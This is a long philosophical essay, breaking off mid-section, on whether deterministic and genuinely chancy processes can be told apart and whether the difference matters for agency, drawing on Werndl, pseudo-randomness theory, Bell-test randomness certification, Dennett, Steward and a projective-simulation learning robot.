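The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov hoped to separate deterministic systems from stochastic ones by their entropy, the rate at which observations of a system produce new information in the long run. He expected the deterministic systems of science to have zero entropy and systems that could generate its stochastic processes to have positive entropy. But from the 1960s, mathematicians found positive entropy in many ordinary mechanical systems, including a ball bouncing around a table with rounded obstacles.

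Such systems can resemble chance processes even under very fine observation. If the square in the baker's system is divided into 16 equal cells, an observer who sees which cell the particle is in knows the first two binary digits of *x* and of *y*. After one step she knows the first digit of the new *x* but not the second, so the particle can be in either of two cells, each with probability 1/2. Dividing the square more finely still leaves one unknown digit at every step. The readings are no longer independent like coin tosses, since only two cells can follow any given cell. They form a Markov process, in which the probabilities for the next reading depend only on the present one. For any accuracy the observer chooses, some Markov process stays within that distance of the particle's true position.

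### Which description should the observer prefer?

The philosopher Patrick Suppes concluded from results like these that an observer of a chaotic system may choose either a deterministic or a stochastic model. John Winnie disagreed in 1998. If a stochastic model fits the measurements at one level of accuracy, a more accurate instrument will distinguish finer readings and require a new stochastic model, and a still more accurate instrument will require another. A single deterministic model accounts for the measurements at all these levels. Winnie thought that the series of finer models gave "ample—inductive—reason for believing that the deterministic model is correct".

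Werndl, in *Evidence for the Deterministic or the Indeterministic Description?*, accepts this argument if there is in principle no limit to how fine observations can be. A stochastic model with finitely many outcomes will then eventually fail, because it cannot represent the finer distinctions. In *Observational Equivalence of Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* (2011), Werndl calls this conclusion trivial.

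She rejects the argument when measurement accuracy has a limit, whether in principle or because of current technology. Suppose the particle really jumps at random between cells a billionth of a millimetre wide, and the best microscope can distinguish only cells a thousand times wider. Each improvement up to that limit would reveal finer cells and require a new stochastic model, as Winnie describes. The pattern he treats as evidence for determinism would therefore appear even in a stochastic world.

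An observer in this position can still have indirect evidence that favors one model. In Werndl's example, results from breeding animals support Darwin's theory of natural selection because a wider evolutionary theory covers both. Similarly, a stochastic model may follow from a theory with independent support, while its deterministic rival follows from no such theory. *On choosing between deterministic and indeterministic models* uses the same reasoning to favor a deterministic model, arguing that a Newtonian model is preferable to a stochastic one if similar Newtonian models have succeeded elsewhere and the stochastic model has no such support.

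The clicks of a Geiger counter and the throws of a die may pass the same statistical tests, yet people can hold that radioactive decay is chancy and a die is not. The most reasonable explanation seems to be that they rely on quantum theory for decay and mechanics for the die, because those theories also explain a great deal else.

### Randomness for observers with limited resources

Werndl's observers have limited eyesight but unlimited ability to calculate. Computer scientists study the opposite case, in which an observer sees every digit but can't do much computing. A pseudo-random generator *G* is a deterministic program that stretches a short random string, the seed *s*, into a much longer one. Let *D* be a test that outputs 1 if a string looks random and 0 if it doesn't. The generator fools *D* if

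|P(*D*(*G*(*s*)) = 1) − P(*D*(*r*) = 1)| ≤ ε,

where *r* is a string of fair coin tosses of the same length as *G*(*s*), and ε is tiny. The usual definition requires *G* to fool every test that runs in a reasonable time.

Suppose the generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits of output. It can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings, so a string produced by coin tosses would almost certainly not be among them. An observer with unlimited computing power could run the generator on every seed and check whether any of them gives the string she observed. At a trillion seeds a second, this search would take about 10^19 years. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator passes all efficient tests if and only if no efficient observer who has read part of the output can guess the next bit correctly noticeably more than half the time.

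Whether the output is random therefore depends on what the observer knows. Someone who learns the seed can predict all of it. The digits of π don't meet the standard, because they have no secret seed and anyone who suspects they come from π can compute them.

Nobody has proved that there is a generator whose output passes every efficient test for randomness. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, which is still unproved. Cryptographers rely on generators that experts have tried and failed to break. But around 1990 Noam Nisan proved a result for observers with very little memory. He constructed a generator that turns a seed of about (log *n*)² bits into *n* bits, and showed that no observer who reads the output once with about log *n* bits of memory can tell it from coin tosses.

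In October 2026 OpenAI released its AI models' proof of a related statement, L = BPL. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits the logarithm is about 20, so the program has room for only a few counters. BPL is the class of problems that a program can solve with the same memory limit if it may also toss coins and must give the right answer with probability at least 2/3 on every input. The proof shows that the two classes are the same. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that the theorem's truth "was never in serious doubt", though a community of researchers had worked on proving it. According to Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), OpenAI has since released a version for the proof checker Lean.

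A program can test whether two junctions in a maze are connected by starting at one and moving at random. It needs to store only its position and step count, and if a route exists, it will very probably reach the other junction within a reasonable number of steps. In 2004 Omer Reingold found a deterministic program that solves the same problem with about as little memory. L = BPL extends this from mazes to every problem that a randomized program of this kind can solve.

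The theorem would be true whether every coin toss followed from the past or none did, so it is not evidence about whether chance exists. It also doesn't provide a way to predict a given series of tosses, because the deterministic program only has to reach the same yes-or-no answer as the randomized one. The theorem covers only programs with very little memory. The corresponding claim for programs with limited running time, P = BPP, is a separate and stronger conjecture, as Aaronson's description of L = BPL implies.

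Simulated evolution is one way to look for a practical difference between a complicated rule and real chance. Tierra is an artificial-life system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for computer time. Russell Standish ran it with its original random number generator, with a cryptographic generator called ISAAC, and with HAVEGE, which he described as a true random source. In early results that Pete Carlton (2005) quotes in *Re: "Free Will Theorem"*, runs with the original generator were distinctly different from the others, but runs with ISAAC and HAVEGE differed little from each other. Standish took this to mean that algorithmic randomness can be good enough to fool learning algorithms, and Carlton pointed out that Dennett had predicted something similar.

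This is weak evidence. Standish called it work in progress and gave no figures in the quoted message. HAVEGE also collects its randomness from hard-to-observe timing variations inside a computer processor. These may well be deterministic, so comparing HAVEGE with a good algorithm may not have compared a rule with genuine chance. The difference from the original generator still suggests that the quality of a pseudo-random source can affect how a simulated population evolves.

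### Two stations instead of one box

Hadley acknowledges one exception to his argument. Bell tests, which are experiments on pairs of particles, do distinguish quantum randomness from any classical system if the particles are far apart.

A simplified version uses two measuring stations, too far apart for light to travel between them during a trial. Each station receives a setting, 0 or 1, and returns a bit. A trial counts as a win if the two bits match, except when both settings are 1, when it counts as a win if the bits differ.

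Suppose that a rule fixes each station's reply from its own setting and from whatever the stations carry with them. The first station then has a reply *a*₀ ready for setting 0 and *a*₁ for setting 1, and the second has *b*₀ and *b*₁. To win every time they would need

*a*₀ = *b*₀, *a*₀ = *b*₁, *a*₁ = *b*₀ and *a*₁ ≠ *b*₁.

The first three conditions make all four replies equal, which contradicts the last. So the stations must lose on at least one of the four combinations of settings, and if all four are equally common, they win at most 75 per cent of the time. Longer lists or more cogs don't help, because the limit applies to every line of the list. Quantum mechanics predicts that the stations can win about 85 per cent of the time if they measure entangled particles, which can only be fully described together. Experimenters have repeatedly exceeded the 75 per cent limit.

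*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes a public source of random numbers in Boulder, Colorado, based on a test of this kind. The stations are about 110 metres apart, which light covers in roughly 370 nanoseconds. A laser produces pairs of entangled photons. While each pair is in flight, a random number generator at each station picks one of two angles for measuring polarisation. A run of 15 million trials takes about a minute.

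The raw results are too biased to use directly as random numbers. Computers check statistically that a run contains at least 820 bits of min-entropy, which means that, up to a tiny allowance for error, nobody had more than a 2^(−820) chance of guessing the whole record. They then condense the run into 512 almost perfectly uniform bits. The error in the bits' uniformity, multiplied by the probability that the procedure succeeds, is at most 2^(−64), or about 5 × 10^(−20). In the first 40 days the procedure succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, and most of the failures came from software errors in the timing equipment.

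Kavuri and colleagues list the assumptions behind this guarantee:

- No signal travels faster than light.
- The choice of settings is independent of the measuring devices.
- The measurements of time and distance are accurate.
- The recording devices work faithfully and are secure.

The condensing step also needs a random seed, which a separate public service supplies. The experiment can therefore certify random bits only if it already has others that are independent of the apparatus.

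The second assumption is the hardest to check. If earlier events had fixed both the settings and the photons' behaviour, a hidden list could include the settings for each trial and give winning replies every time. Physicists call this possibility superdeterminism. Critics object that it would undermine experiments in general, since a drug trial also assumes that how patients are allocated is independent of how they would respond. No Bell test can rule it out, because choosing the settings differently only changes what the hidden list must contain.

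Bohm's theory avoids the 75 per cent limit in another way. It is deterministic, but it lets the setting at one station instantly affect the result at the other. People can't use this influence to send messages because they can't know the particles' positions precisely enough. Suppose someone at the second station knew in advance how both stations would reply to every pair of settings. If the stations beat the limit, at least one station's reply must depend on the other's setting. If the second station's reply does, she could work out the first station's setting from it and so receive a message faster than light. If such messages are impossible, nobody can have this knowledge, even if a rule fixes every result. Kavuri and colleagues therefore certify only that the bits were unpredictable to anyone subject to their assumptions, which leaves open whether a transition function produced them.

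In Edward Nelson's version of quantum mechanics, particles move at random, yet the theory is empirically equivalent to Bohm's deterministic one. Wuthrich (2010) asks whether this equivalence means that evidence cannot settle whether determinism is true. He also examines and rejects two mathematical arguments for indeterminism. One starts from Gleason's theorem, which restricts the ways of assigning probabilities to quantum measurements. The other starts from John Conway and Simon Kochen's "free will theorem," under which, if experimenters' choices of setting are not a function of the past, particles' responses are not either.

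A Bell test needs two distant stations whose settings the experimenter can vary, so it can't be run on a single box with a lamp. Hadley finds it inconceivable that the necessary conditions exist in human heads. Buyers of a Geiger box have to trust a physical model of how it works, and Kavuri and colleagues say the same of most hardware random number generators. Once someone has written down even the certified bits, nothing in them shows where they came from, and an engineer could cut all 512 into a wheel for the tea-drinking automaton.

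## Why did Dennett think the difference explains nothing about agency?

Dennett (1978), in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want*, compared two versions of a person making a hard decision, one where genuine chance influences which considerations come to mind and one where a deterministic process that only looks random does so. He concluded that the two descriptions would have "no clearly testable and contrary implications", even for scientists who had mapped the whole process in the brain.

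The essay is about free will. The libertarians in its title are philosophers who hold that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out. The essay doesn't mention transition functions, but as Brincker (2015) notes in *Evolution Beyond Determinism*, Dennett later defined a deterministic universe as one whose "transition rules" fix exactly which state follows each state. The two versions of the person differ in just this respect.

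Dennett did not set out a full argument about agency in one place. A reconstruction from his writings runs as follows:

1. People ascribe agency to a system because the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in its behaviour.
2. That pattern is the same whether the variation in the behaviour comes from genuine or apparent chance.
3. So finding out which kind of chance is at work adds nothing to the case for calling the system an agent.

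This counts equally against the view that indeterminism makes a system an agent and the view that complexity does. On Dennett's account, neither of the two boxes with lamps is an agent, because ascribing goals to them wouldn't help anyone predict the flashes.

### What makes a pattern real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counted a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete listing. One of his examples is a picture with ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to make five black bars. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but the rule for the bars takes far fewer. If noise has flipped a few of the dots, stating the rule and then listing the exceptions is still shorter. If one dot in a hundred is wrong, there are about nine exceptions, and ten bits are enough to identify each, so listing them takes about 90 bits.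 If noise flips each dot with probability 1/2, the bars disappear and the rule no longer shortens the description.

A pattern of this kind exists whether or not anyone has found the shorter description. Dennett illustrated this with two people who bet on the next dot. Jones bets on the bars and allows for a certain number of errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work harder. Both get rich, which shows that both patterns are real. Jones may get richer than Brown, because he can place more bets while Brown is calculating.

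Using the intentional stance is like betting on the bars. Someone who throws a brick at a man can predict that he will duck without tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his nerves to his muscles. She will sometimes be wrong, but she avoids an enormous amount of calculation.

Observers still have some choice about which beliefs to ascribe to a person. Brown and Jones might ascribe slightly different beliefs to a woman called Ella, predict her actions equally well for years, and then disagree about whether she will kill herself. Dennett held that there need not be a deeper fact that makes one interpretation correct, even after she has acted.

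The noise in Dennett's pictures came from a pseudo-random program. If a Geiger tube flipped the same proportion of dots, the bars and Jones's winnings would be unaffected, but Brown might do worse because he would have no program to discover. Dennett acknowledged in a footnote that a short program can specify an endless series of random-looking numbers. So by his own definition, a long run of pseudo-random noise contains a real pattern that genuine noise lacks. Although this means that some patterns depend on the source of the noise, the argument about agency only requires that the patterns people use to ascribe beliefs and goals stay the same when the source changes.

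### Observers who can compute everything

In *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagined Martians who, like Laplace's intelligence, could predict people by doing any calculation instantly. He argued that they would still be missing "something perfectly objective", namely the patterns in human behaviour that an observer can describe only in terms of beliefs and goals. On this view, the intentional stance does more than save people long calculations, so agency would not disappear for an observer who could do them all instantly.

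In *True Believers*, Dennett describes a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. Martians predict every movement of his fingers as he dials and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order with many other movements and sounds, with the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this don't know what those movements and sounds have in common.

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a computer model that puts a human observer in the Martians' position, because the observer can see the full state and apply the rules without error. Each cell in a grid is on or off and has eight neighbours. If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next step. With any other number, it is off. A row of three cells that are on therefore becomes a column of three, then a row again.

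Larger arrangements of cells can work as a universal computer, so one of them could play chess. Dennett quotes William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10^13 cells, which at a millimetre each would fill a screen about 3 kilometres across. Predicting a move cell by cell would mean updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or roughly 10^18 updates. An observer who knew which cells represented which pieces could instead predict the move by looking for the best one, as with any chess computer. Her prediction might fail if stray debris broke the machine, but she would be treating it as a chess player, even though its transition function is simple and she knows it completely.

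An observer who could do 10^18 updates in an instant wouldn't need this shortcut, but a fable in *Two Black Boxes* (Dennett, 1992) suggests what she would still lack. Pressing button *a* on one box makes a red light flash on the other, and pressing button *b* makes a green light flash. Scientists discover that each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits along the wire between the boxes. Each box contains an ordinary computer, and the scientists can trace every step from a string's arrival to the flash. But they can't say what the strings that make the red light flash have in common, or predict the effect of a new string without simulating the second box. If they change a single bit in a string, an amber light almost always comes on.

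The mystery ends when the builders, Al and Bo, arrive. Each had filled his computer with facts about the world. Button *a* makes Al's computer choose a statement that is true according to its database, translate it into English and send it in code. Bo's computer checks the statement against its own database and flashes red if it is true according to that one too. Button *b* sends a falsehood. The amber light means that the string isn't a proper English sentence. Anyone who knows this can produce strings that turn the light red by encoding obvious truths, such as that whales don't fly.

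An observer with unlimited computing power could run all 2^10,000 possible strings and list the colour each one produces. Her complete list still wouldn't explain why two computers with different programs agree. They agree because both databases consist mostly of truths about the same world. Dennett allowed that some hopelessly complicated description in terms of bits must pick out the red strings, but he thought that only a description in terms of meaning or belief could do so compactly and explain the regularity.

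The fable is about belief rather than agency, since neither box pursues a goal, but the stockbroker and the chess player extend the point to action. This is a good reply to the claim that the pattern vanishes for an observer who can compute everything. She can predict behaviour without ascribing beliefs and goals, but she needs them to explain why different movements count as the same action. Someone who regards the intentional stance purely as a way to save labour should therefore accept that its value depends on the observer's limits.

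### Does the source of the variation change the pattern?

Al's box selects its statements using an internal clock that ticks millions of times a second, which Dennett called "as good as random". If a Geiger tube replaced the clock, pressing button *a* would still turn on the red light.

Dennett's 1978 essay contains a similar case with a human subject. A device records a person's answers to ten easy questions. For each question, a radioactive source determines whether the person must answer with buttons or with foot pedals. A physicist who knows the person's exact state and all the laws of nature can't predict whether a finger or a foot will move. Ten questions allow 2^10, or 1,024, sequences of finger and foot movements. But anyone who assumes the person knows the answers and wants the promised reward can predict all ten answers.

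Dennett called this a cheap trick, because the physicist can still predict what the person will do given each instruction, and perhaps more reliably. The case isolates the effect of chance. If a pseudo-random program replaces the radioactive source, a physicist who knows the program can also predict the finger and foot movements, but the prediction of the answers doesn't change. In *Reflections on Sam Harris’ “Free Will”*, Dennett (2017) used a version in which the person must answer three questions to save the world from a space pirate. He argued that quantum chance in the choice of buttons or pedals would not reduce the person's credit for the right answers.

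Chance inside a person can be equally unimportant. When a shopper who wants tomato soup faces several hundred identical cans, a random process in his brain may settle which one he takes. We can explain why he bought soup without knowing why he took that can. Dennett noted that predictions can even build on one another without such details. In the summer of 1974, people could foresee that Richard Nixon would resign and that Gerald Ford would then become president, without knowing whether Nixon would mumble. Dennett accepted that such a detail might occasionally have important effects.

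Dennett compared genuine and apparent chance in a harder case, where chance affects the decision itself. An academic called Jones must choose between jobs at Chicago and Swarthmore. Considerations A to F occur to her, and she chooses Swarthmore. If G had occurred to her too, she would have chosen Chicago. If chance determines whether G comes to mind, even someone who knows all her beliefs and wishes can predict only which job she will choose if it does and which if it doesn't. Afterwards, either choice would make sense given what she had considered. Dennett thought that if chance belonged anywhere in a decision, it belonged at this early stage, when considerations come to mind, because nobody should want a coin toss to intervene after they have worked out the best option.

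Dennett argued that the result would be the same if the considerations depended on something arbitrary but deterministic, such as what Jones had eaten for breakfast. He was right that her reasons explain her choice equally well in both versions. But an observer who knew her full state and the rule could predict her decision in the deterministic version, whereas nobody could if genuine chance were involved.

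Patrick Suppes thought that no data could decide between determinism and indeterminism. In *Voluntary Motion, Biological Computation, and Free Will*, he looked for an account of free will that required neither.

Christopher Taylor and Dennett made the same point about competence using chess programs. Bob Doyle quotes their argument in *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* on his website, Information Philosopher. A chess program may use a pseudo-random number generator to vary its moves, but it will play exactly the same varied series of games if someone restarts the computer from the same state. Replacing the generator with a Geiger counter would make the series different each time, but Taylor and Dennett thought this would add no worthwhile abilities. If one program beats another nine times in ten, it does so because it searches ahead and evaluates positions better, whichever source of variation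 it uses.

To decide whether a deterministic program or person could have done otherwise, Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, considered a set *X* of possible worlds similar to the actual one. Their example comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it. His claim is true if he holes it in at least one world in *X*. If *X* includes worlds in which years of lessons have turned a hopeless golfer into a champion, the claim is too easy to satisfy. If *X* contains only worlds identical to the actual one up to the putt, then under determinism Austin misses in all of them. Taylor and Dennett saw no good reason to make *X* that narrow.

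In 2017 Dennett supported this by asking how one would test Austin's ability. One might set up ten similar putts and count the successes. The wind, the grass and Austin himself would differ slightly each time, and the test needs those differences because an ability has to survive small changes in conditions. Similarly, a car travelling at 60 miles an hour can also go at 80, but not with the accelerator exactly where it is. Dennett had already argued in 1984, in *I Could Not Have Done Otherwise—So What?*, that responsibility doesn't always require an alternative. His example was Martin Luther, who wasn't trying to avoid blame when he declared that he could do no other.

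Some philosophers still want choices to be open in a stronger sense. One is Christian List, who thinks choices are open at a higher level of description than physics. In Nautilus' *Yes, Determinists, There Is Free Will*, he describes finding small gaps in Dennett's books.

### When an opponent can use the rule

A deterministic source of variation can be a serious weakness if an opponent discovers how it works. *From computer determinism to real world indeterminism* (2009) retells a case from Gary McGraw's book *Exploiting Software*. An online poker site published its method of shuffling to show that the game was fair. With the method and a clock, an intruder could narrow the shuffle down to about 10,000 possible sequences, then use the first five visible cards to identify the right one and learn everyone's hand. It is plausible that five cards were enough, because they can come up in about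 312 million orders, so the chance that a second sequence among the 10,000 would also fit them is about 1 in 30,000.

Dennett accepted an exception of this kind, according to Doyle in Information Philosopher's *Dennett's Indeterminism Challenge* (2010). In a discussion of quantum cryptography, he agreed that genuine chance is better than a pseudo-random sequence for encrypting messages, because an eavesdropper might discover the algorithm that generates the sequence.

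The poker site was vulnerable mainly because its generator had so few possible starting points. A good generator with a long secret seed would have had too many for the intruder to search. If the shuffle had depended on genuine chance, he couldn't have calculated it however powerful his computer was, but he could still have cheated if he could read the shuffled deck from the site's memory.

This exception matters to Dennett's argument because it applies to competing agents as well as to codes and card games. A hare that zigzags to escape a fox relies on the fox not foreseeing its next turn. If the turns follow a short rule and the fox learns it, the fox will catch the hare more often, and anyone who predicts the chase by ascribing goals to the two animals will have to change her forecasts. If the turns are truly random, the fox has no such rule to learn. So the source of the variation can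 affect how often an agent achieves its goals, and therefore the pattern in its behaviour.

The difference doesn't affect whether the hare is an agent, since a wish to escape explains its running in both cases. Dennett's conclusion still holds, but his premise that the pattern stays the same is true only as long as nobody who interacts with the system can exploit the rule.

### New ideas, mutations and controllers

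Doyle also thinks creativity requires genuine chance. Information Philosopher cites Gregory Chaitin's result that a pseudo-random sequence contains no more information than the algorithm that generates it. Doyle infers that if determinism were true, every apparently new idea would already be present in the past.

Chaitin's measure of information, however, is the length of the shortest description, and working out what a short description produces may take a lot of computation, as it appears to for Rule 30. An idea could likewise be determined by past events even though nobody had thought of it before. Dennett took his account of invention from the poet Paul Valéry, who wrote that one part of the mind makes up combinations and another recognises the valuable ones. A pupil who constructs a geometrical proof is its author in this sense, even if thousands of pupils have found the same proof before.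 Recognising a good combination takes the same skill whether genuine or apparent chance produced it.

This reply answers only part of Doyle's worry. If determinism is true, the distant past settled what every thinker would come up with, and some people find that intolerable no matter how well a thinker chooses. Dennett admitted in 1978 that his model did little to relieve such feelings, and that perhaps only denying determinism could. He argued that genuine chance adds nothing to the explanation of action, and people can accept that and still care about chance for other reasons.

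Doyle argues from evolution that living things had access to quantum randomness for billions of years before anyone wrote a pseudo-random algorithm. Information Philosopher gives the example of cosmic rays that damage DNA and cause mutations. Quantum events may well supply much of the variation that natural selection acts on, but this doesn't show that deterministic variation would have failed. Apparent chance doesn't require an algorithm or a programmer, since collisions between molecules in a deterministic world could also alter genes in ways unrelated to what an organism needed. By Doyle's account, Dennett pointed to artificial-life programs, in which virtual creatures evolve by computation.

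Doyle's argument is stronger against an imaginary controller that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. The controller wants a man to do *A* and will interfere only if he sees a sign that the man is about to do something else. Doyle draws on Robert Kane's reply that if the choice is undetermined, no earlier sign can reliably show what the man will choose. The controller must then either let the man choose or interfere beforehand, and if he interferes, he is responsible for the result. If the man were deterministic and the controller could read his full state, the controller could choose not to interfere whenever the man was going to do *A* anyway.

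The difference between a rule and genuine chance matters to this controller because it limits when he can interfere. But when he doesn't interfere, it doesn't change how others should explain the man's choice, because the man's reasons for doing *A* are the same in both cases.

### Is the Game of Life too simple a model?

Brincker objects that Dennett's models leave out what makes the real world difficult. In the Game of Life, time moves in steps, every cell is definitely on or off, and the observer can see the entire state. Physical reality may have no bottom level of this kind.

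Dennett recognised part of the problem. After defining determinism in terms of transition rules, he asked how exact a description of a state must be and which properties of each particle it must include. To avoid these questions, he turned to imaginary universes of indivisible points in a digital space. There, determinism holds for a set of possible histories if any two histories that share one state also share every later state. Brincker replies that this leaves out matter and change, and suggests that the real world may consist of interactions at every level.

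If there is no bottom level, there may be no complete state for a transition function to act on, and so no answer to whether such a function exists. This would be a greater problem for people who think agency depends on the answer than for Dennett, who relies on patterns in behaviour. His chess example shows only that the pattern of a chess player can exist in a fully deterministic world, so it does not require the real world to resemble the Game of Life.

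Brincker also points out that Dennett relies on a God's-eye view that he says nobody can reach. Dennett uses this view to argue that the future consists of whatever will happen, whether or not determinism is true. But his argument about agency doesn't depend on it, because the cases of Jones and the soup buyer involve observers with ordinary limits. He needs the Martians only to answer critics who think a perfect observer would find no agents.

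Brincker also argues that autonomy depends partly on being able to hide and reveal things selectively, which a completely visible world seems to rule out. This point is harder to dismiss, but only an observer outside the Game of Life can see the whole grid. Each cell responds just to its eight neighbours, so two chess players inside the same grid could keep their plans from each other, much as the hare keeps its next turn from the fox. They could do so even though the grid's rule involves no chance.

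## Does agency need choices that physics leaves open?

Dennett took agency to be a matter of patterns in behaviour, so the source of the variation made little difference to him. The philosopher Helen Steward starts from what an agent does at the moment it acts. In her book *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argues that nothing in a deterministic world could act. Her claim covers much more than human free will. Clarke explains in *Agency and Incompatibilism* that Steward counts dancing and absent-mindedly scratching one's head as actions, and cows, spiders and perhaps earthworms as agents.

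### Settling a question by acting

*AJP Book Note*, Eagle's review of the book, quotes the book's overall argument against determinism. The argument is that the future is not open if determinism is true, but is open if there are animals that move themselves. Such animals exist, and even one, such as a cow walking across a field, is enough for the argument to conclude that determinism is false.

The claim about self-moving animals carries most of the weight. Steward's case for it runs roughly as follows:

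1. An agent makes its body, or some part of it, move.
2. This counts as acting only if something is up to the agent at the time, such as whether, when or how it moves a leg.
3. A matter is up to the agent only if the agent settles it by acting.
4. Nobody can settle a matter that something has already settled.
5. If determinism is true, the distant past settled everything that happened later.
6. So nothing in a deterministic world acts.

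Clarke suggests a more exact definition of settling. An action at time *t* settles whether *p* is true if the action guarantees *p* or guarantees not-*p*, and nothing before *t* guaranteed either. A cow that lifts its left foreleg at noon settles whether it does so then if nothing before noon had guaranteed or ruled out the movement. If the world were deterministic, its full state at eleven o'clock would already have guaranteed the movement or ruled it out.

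Steward accepts that stones and masses of water cause things, and that they could do so in a deterministic world, so the conflict between agency and determinism doesn't come from causing a movement. Settling isn't enough for agency either, since she allows that an unstable atom can settle a matter by emitting a particle. The Geiger box therefore settles every second whether its lamp lights, but it isn't an agent. Steward's *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee* (2014) adds that, on her concept of agency, an agent also has something like a body that it can move, some form of subjectivity, and at least simple states such as wanting, trying or perceiving.

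Premise 5 draws on a common intuition, which Peter van Inwagen developed into the consequence argument. The laws of nature aren't up to us, and neither is what happened before we were born. If together they determine what we do, our actions don't seem to be up to us either.

Clarke objects that "settle" has more than one meaning. In Steward's own example of four dominoes in a row, the fall of the third settles whether the fourth falls, even though the push on the first had already guaranteed it. She answers that the third domino doesn't settle anything *at the time* it falls, but Clarke thinks people can settle things at the time, in an ordinary sense that is compatible with determinism. Suppose he reads about the Kennedy assassination and then makes up his mind whether Oswald acted alone. He settles what he believes at that moment, because his mind wasn't made up before. Earlier conditions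 may still have guaranteed that he would reach this belief. If agency requires only this kind of settling, premise 4 is false.

Steward concedes that adding a time doesn't separate the two meanings, but replies that people's actual concept of agency involves the stronger one, and that this is an empirical matter. She cites intuitions that philosophers often report and developmental psychology on how children come to understand animal activity, but doesn't claim that this evidence is conclusive. *A Strong Compatibilist Account of Settling* offers her opponents another definition, which is more demanding than the weak one she considers on their behalf and rejects, but is still compatible with determinism.

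Even if Steward is right about the concept, it doesn't follow that cows satisfy it. Eagle points out that people once thought of a well-adapted animal as the work of a designer. When they accepted evolution, they kept calling animals well adapted but gave up the idea of a designer. He expects the same to happen if physicists find deterministic laws for every constituent of animal bodies. This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions about physics from the existence of animals. If Bohm's deterministic theory were true, Steward would have to say that no cow had ever walked across a field under its own power. Most people would say instead that walking doesn't require settling in her sense.

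### What does chance add?

Even if Steward is right that agents need an open future, they face the opposite problem that an undetermined action looks like an accident. Briegel and Müller (2015), in *A Chance for Attributable Agency*, present the two problems as a dilemma. Whether the past fixes what an agent does or chance decides it, the agent seems to make no difference.

Van Inwagen's replay argument illustrates the second problem. If God returned the world 1,000 times to exactly its state just before a cat pushed a book off a table, the cat might push the book in 700 replays and not in the other 300. The cat starts every replay with the same wishes and the same past, so nothing about it distinguishes the 700 from the 300. The push looks like an event that had a probability of 0.7 and simply happened.

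According to the luck objection, if physics leaves a choice open, a person's reasons just before it are the same whichever way she chooses, so they can't explain why she did one thing rather than the other. *The Disutility of Indeterminism* (2025) asks why anyone would want the power to act against what her character, desires and deliberation determine, since that power would separate her from her own choice.

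Part of this objection has an answer. In Briegel and Müller's example, which resembles Dennett's soup buyer, someone who likes both vanilla and chocolate ice cream has a good reason to take vanilla, although that reason doesn't explain why he didn't take chocolate. According to Philosophy Now, Steward replies to Alfred Mele, a philosopher who defends a version of the objection, that his model of deciding is false. A man who weighs many reasons for moving in and none against, and then decides to move in, doesn't seem lucky. Her theory can accommodate him, because when or how he moves in could stay open until he acts. But when the reasons are evenly balanced and the choice between them is due to chance, she still has to explain what the open alternative gives the agent.

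### A robot that decides by chance

Briegel and Müller try to answer the replay argument with a machine. In *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence*, Briegel and De las Cuevas (2011) designed a learning program whose memory is a network of "clips", short fragments of experience such as a remembered sight or movement. When a robot running the program perceives something, the matching clip becomes active, and the activity then moves at random from clip to clip until it reaches one that represents an action. The robot then performs that action.

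Their simplest test is a game in which the robot guards a row of doors. An attacker shows an arrow and then moves one door to the left or right. The robot also moves left or right, and it earns a reward of 1 if it blocks the attacker. Nothing in its memory initially connects either arrow with a direction. Each connection from an arrow *s* to a movement *a* has a weight *h*(*s*, *a*), which starts at 1. The probability of the hop is that weight divided by the total for all the movements connected to the same arrow:

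*p*(*a* | *s*) = *h*(*s*, *a*) / Σ *h*(*s*, *a*′).

Suppose the attacker shows a left arrow. Both weights are 1, so the robot moves left with probability 1/2. If it does and blocks the attacker, the program adds the reward to the connection it used. The weights are now 2 and 1, so the next time the robot sees a left arrow, it will move left with probability 2/3. A second success makes the weights 3 and 1 and the probability 3/4. A wrong move brings no reward and leaves the weights unchanged.

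The program can also forget. The full rule for the connection that the robot has just used is

*h*(new) = *h* − γ(*h* − 1) + λ,

where λ is the reward and γ, between 0 and 1, is the rate of forgetting. For every other connection, λ is 0. With γ at 0.1, the first success again raises the weight to 2, but the second raises it only to 2.9, for a probability of about 0.74. The weight can never exceed 11, so this robot will always move the wrong way at least one time in twelve. Forgetting can still be useful. When Briegel and De las Cuevas reversed the meaning of the arrows after 250 rounds, the more forgetful robots adapted faster, though they blocked fewer attackers in the long run.

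A robot can also try out a movement in memory before making it. Each connection carries a tag that records whether the movement earned a reward last time. If the random walk ends at a movement without a good tag, the program can start the walk again. If each walk has a 2/3 chance of reaching the right movement, allowing up to two walks raises the robot's chance of success to 1 − (1/3)², or 8/9. In larger networks, the program can also combine old clips into new ones, so the robot may act on an episode that never happened.

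The design works reasonably well as a learning method. In *Projective simulation for classical learning agents* (2013), Mautner, Makmal and colleagues ran at least 10,000 simulated agents for most of their tests and found the method competitive with two established ones. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) lists later uses in robotics, simulations of animal behaviour and quantum computation.

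### Does the robot answer the replay argument?

The replay argument treats everything between the starting state and the action as a single toss of a weighted coin. Briegel and Müller object that this leaves out the agent. The robot reaches each action through a series of hops in its memory, and its past experience sets the probabilities of those hops. The probability of 3/4 comes from the two times the robot moved left after seeing that arrow and blocked the attacker. In *A Chance for Attributable Agency*, they describe such hops as undetermined but "not an accident".

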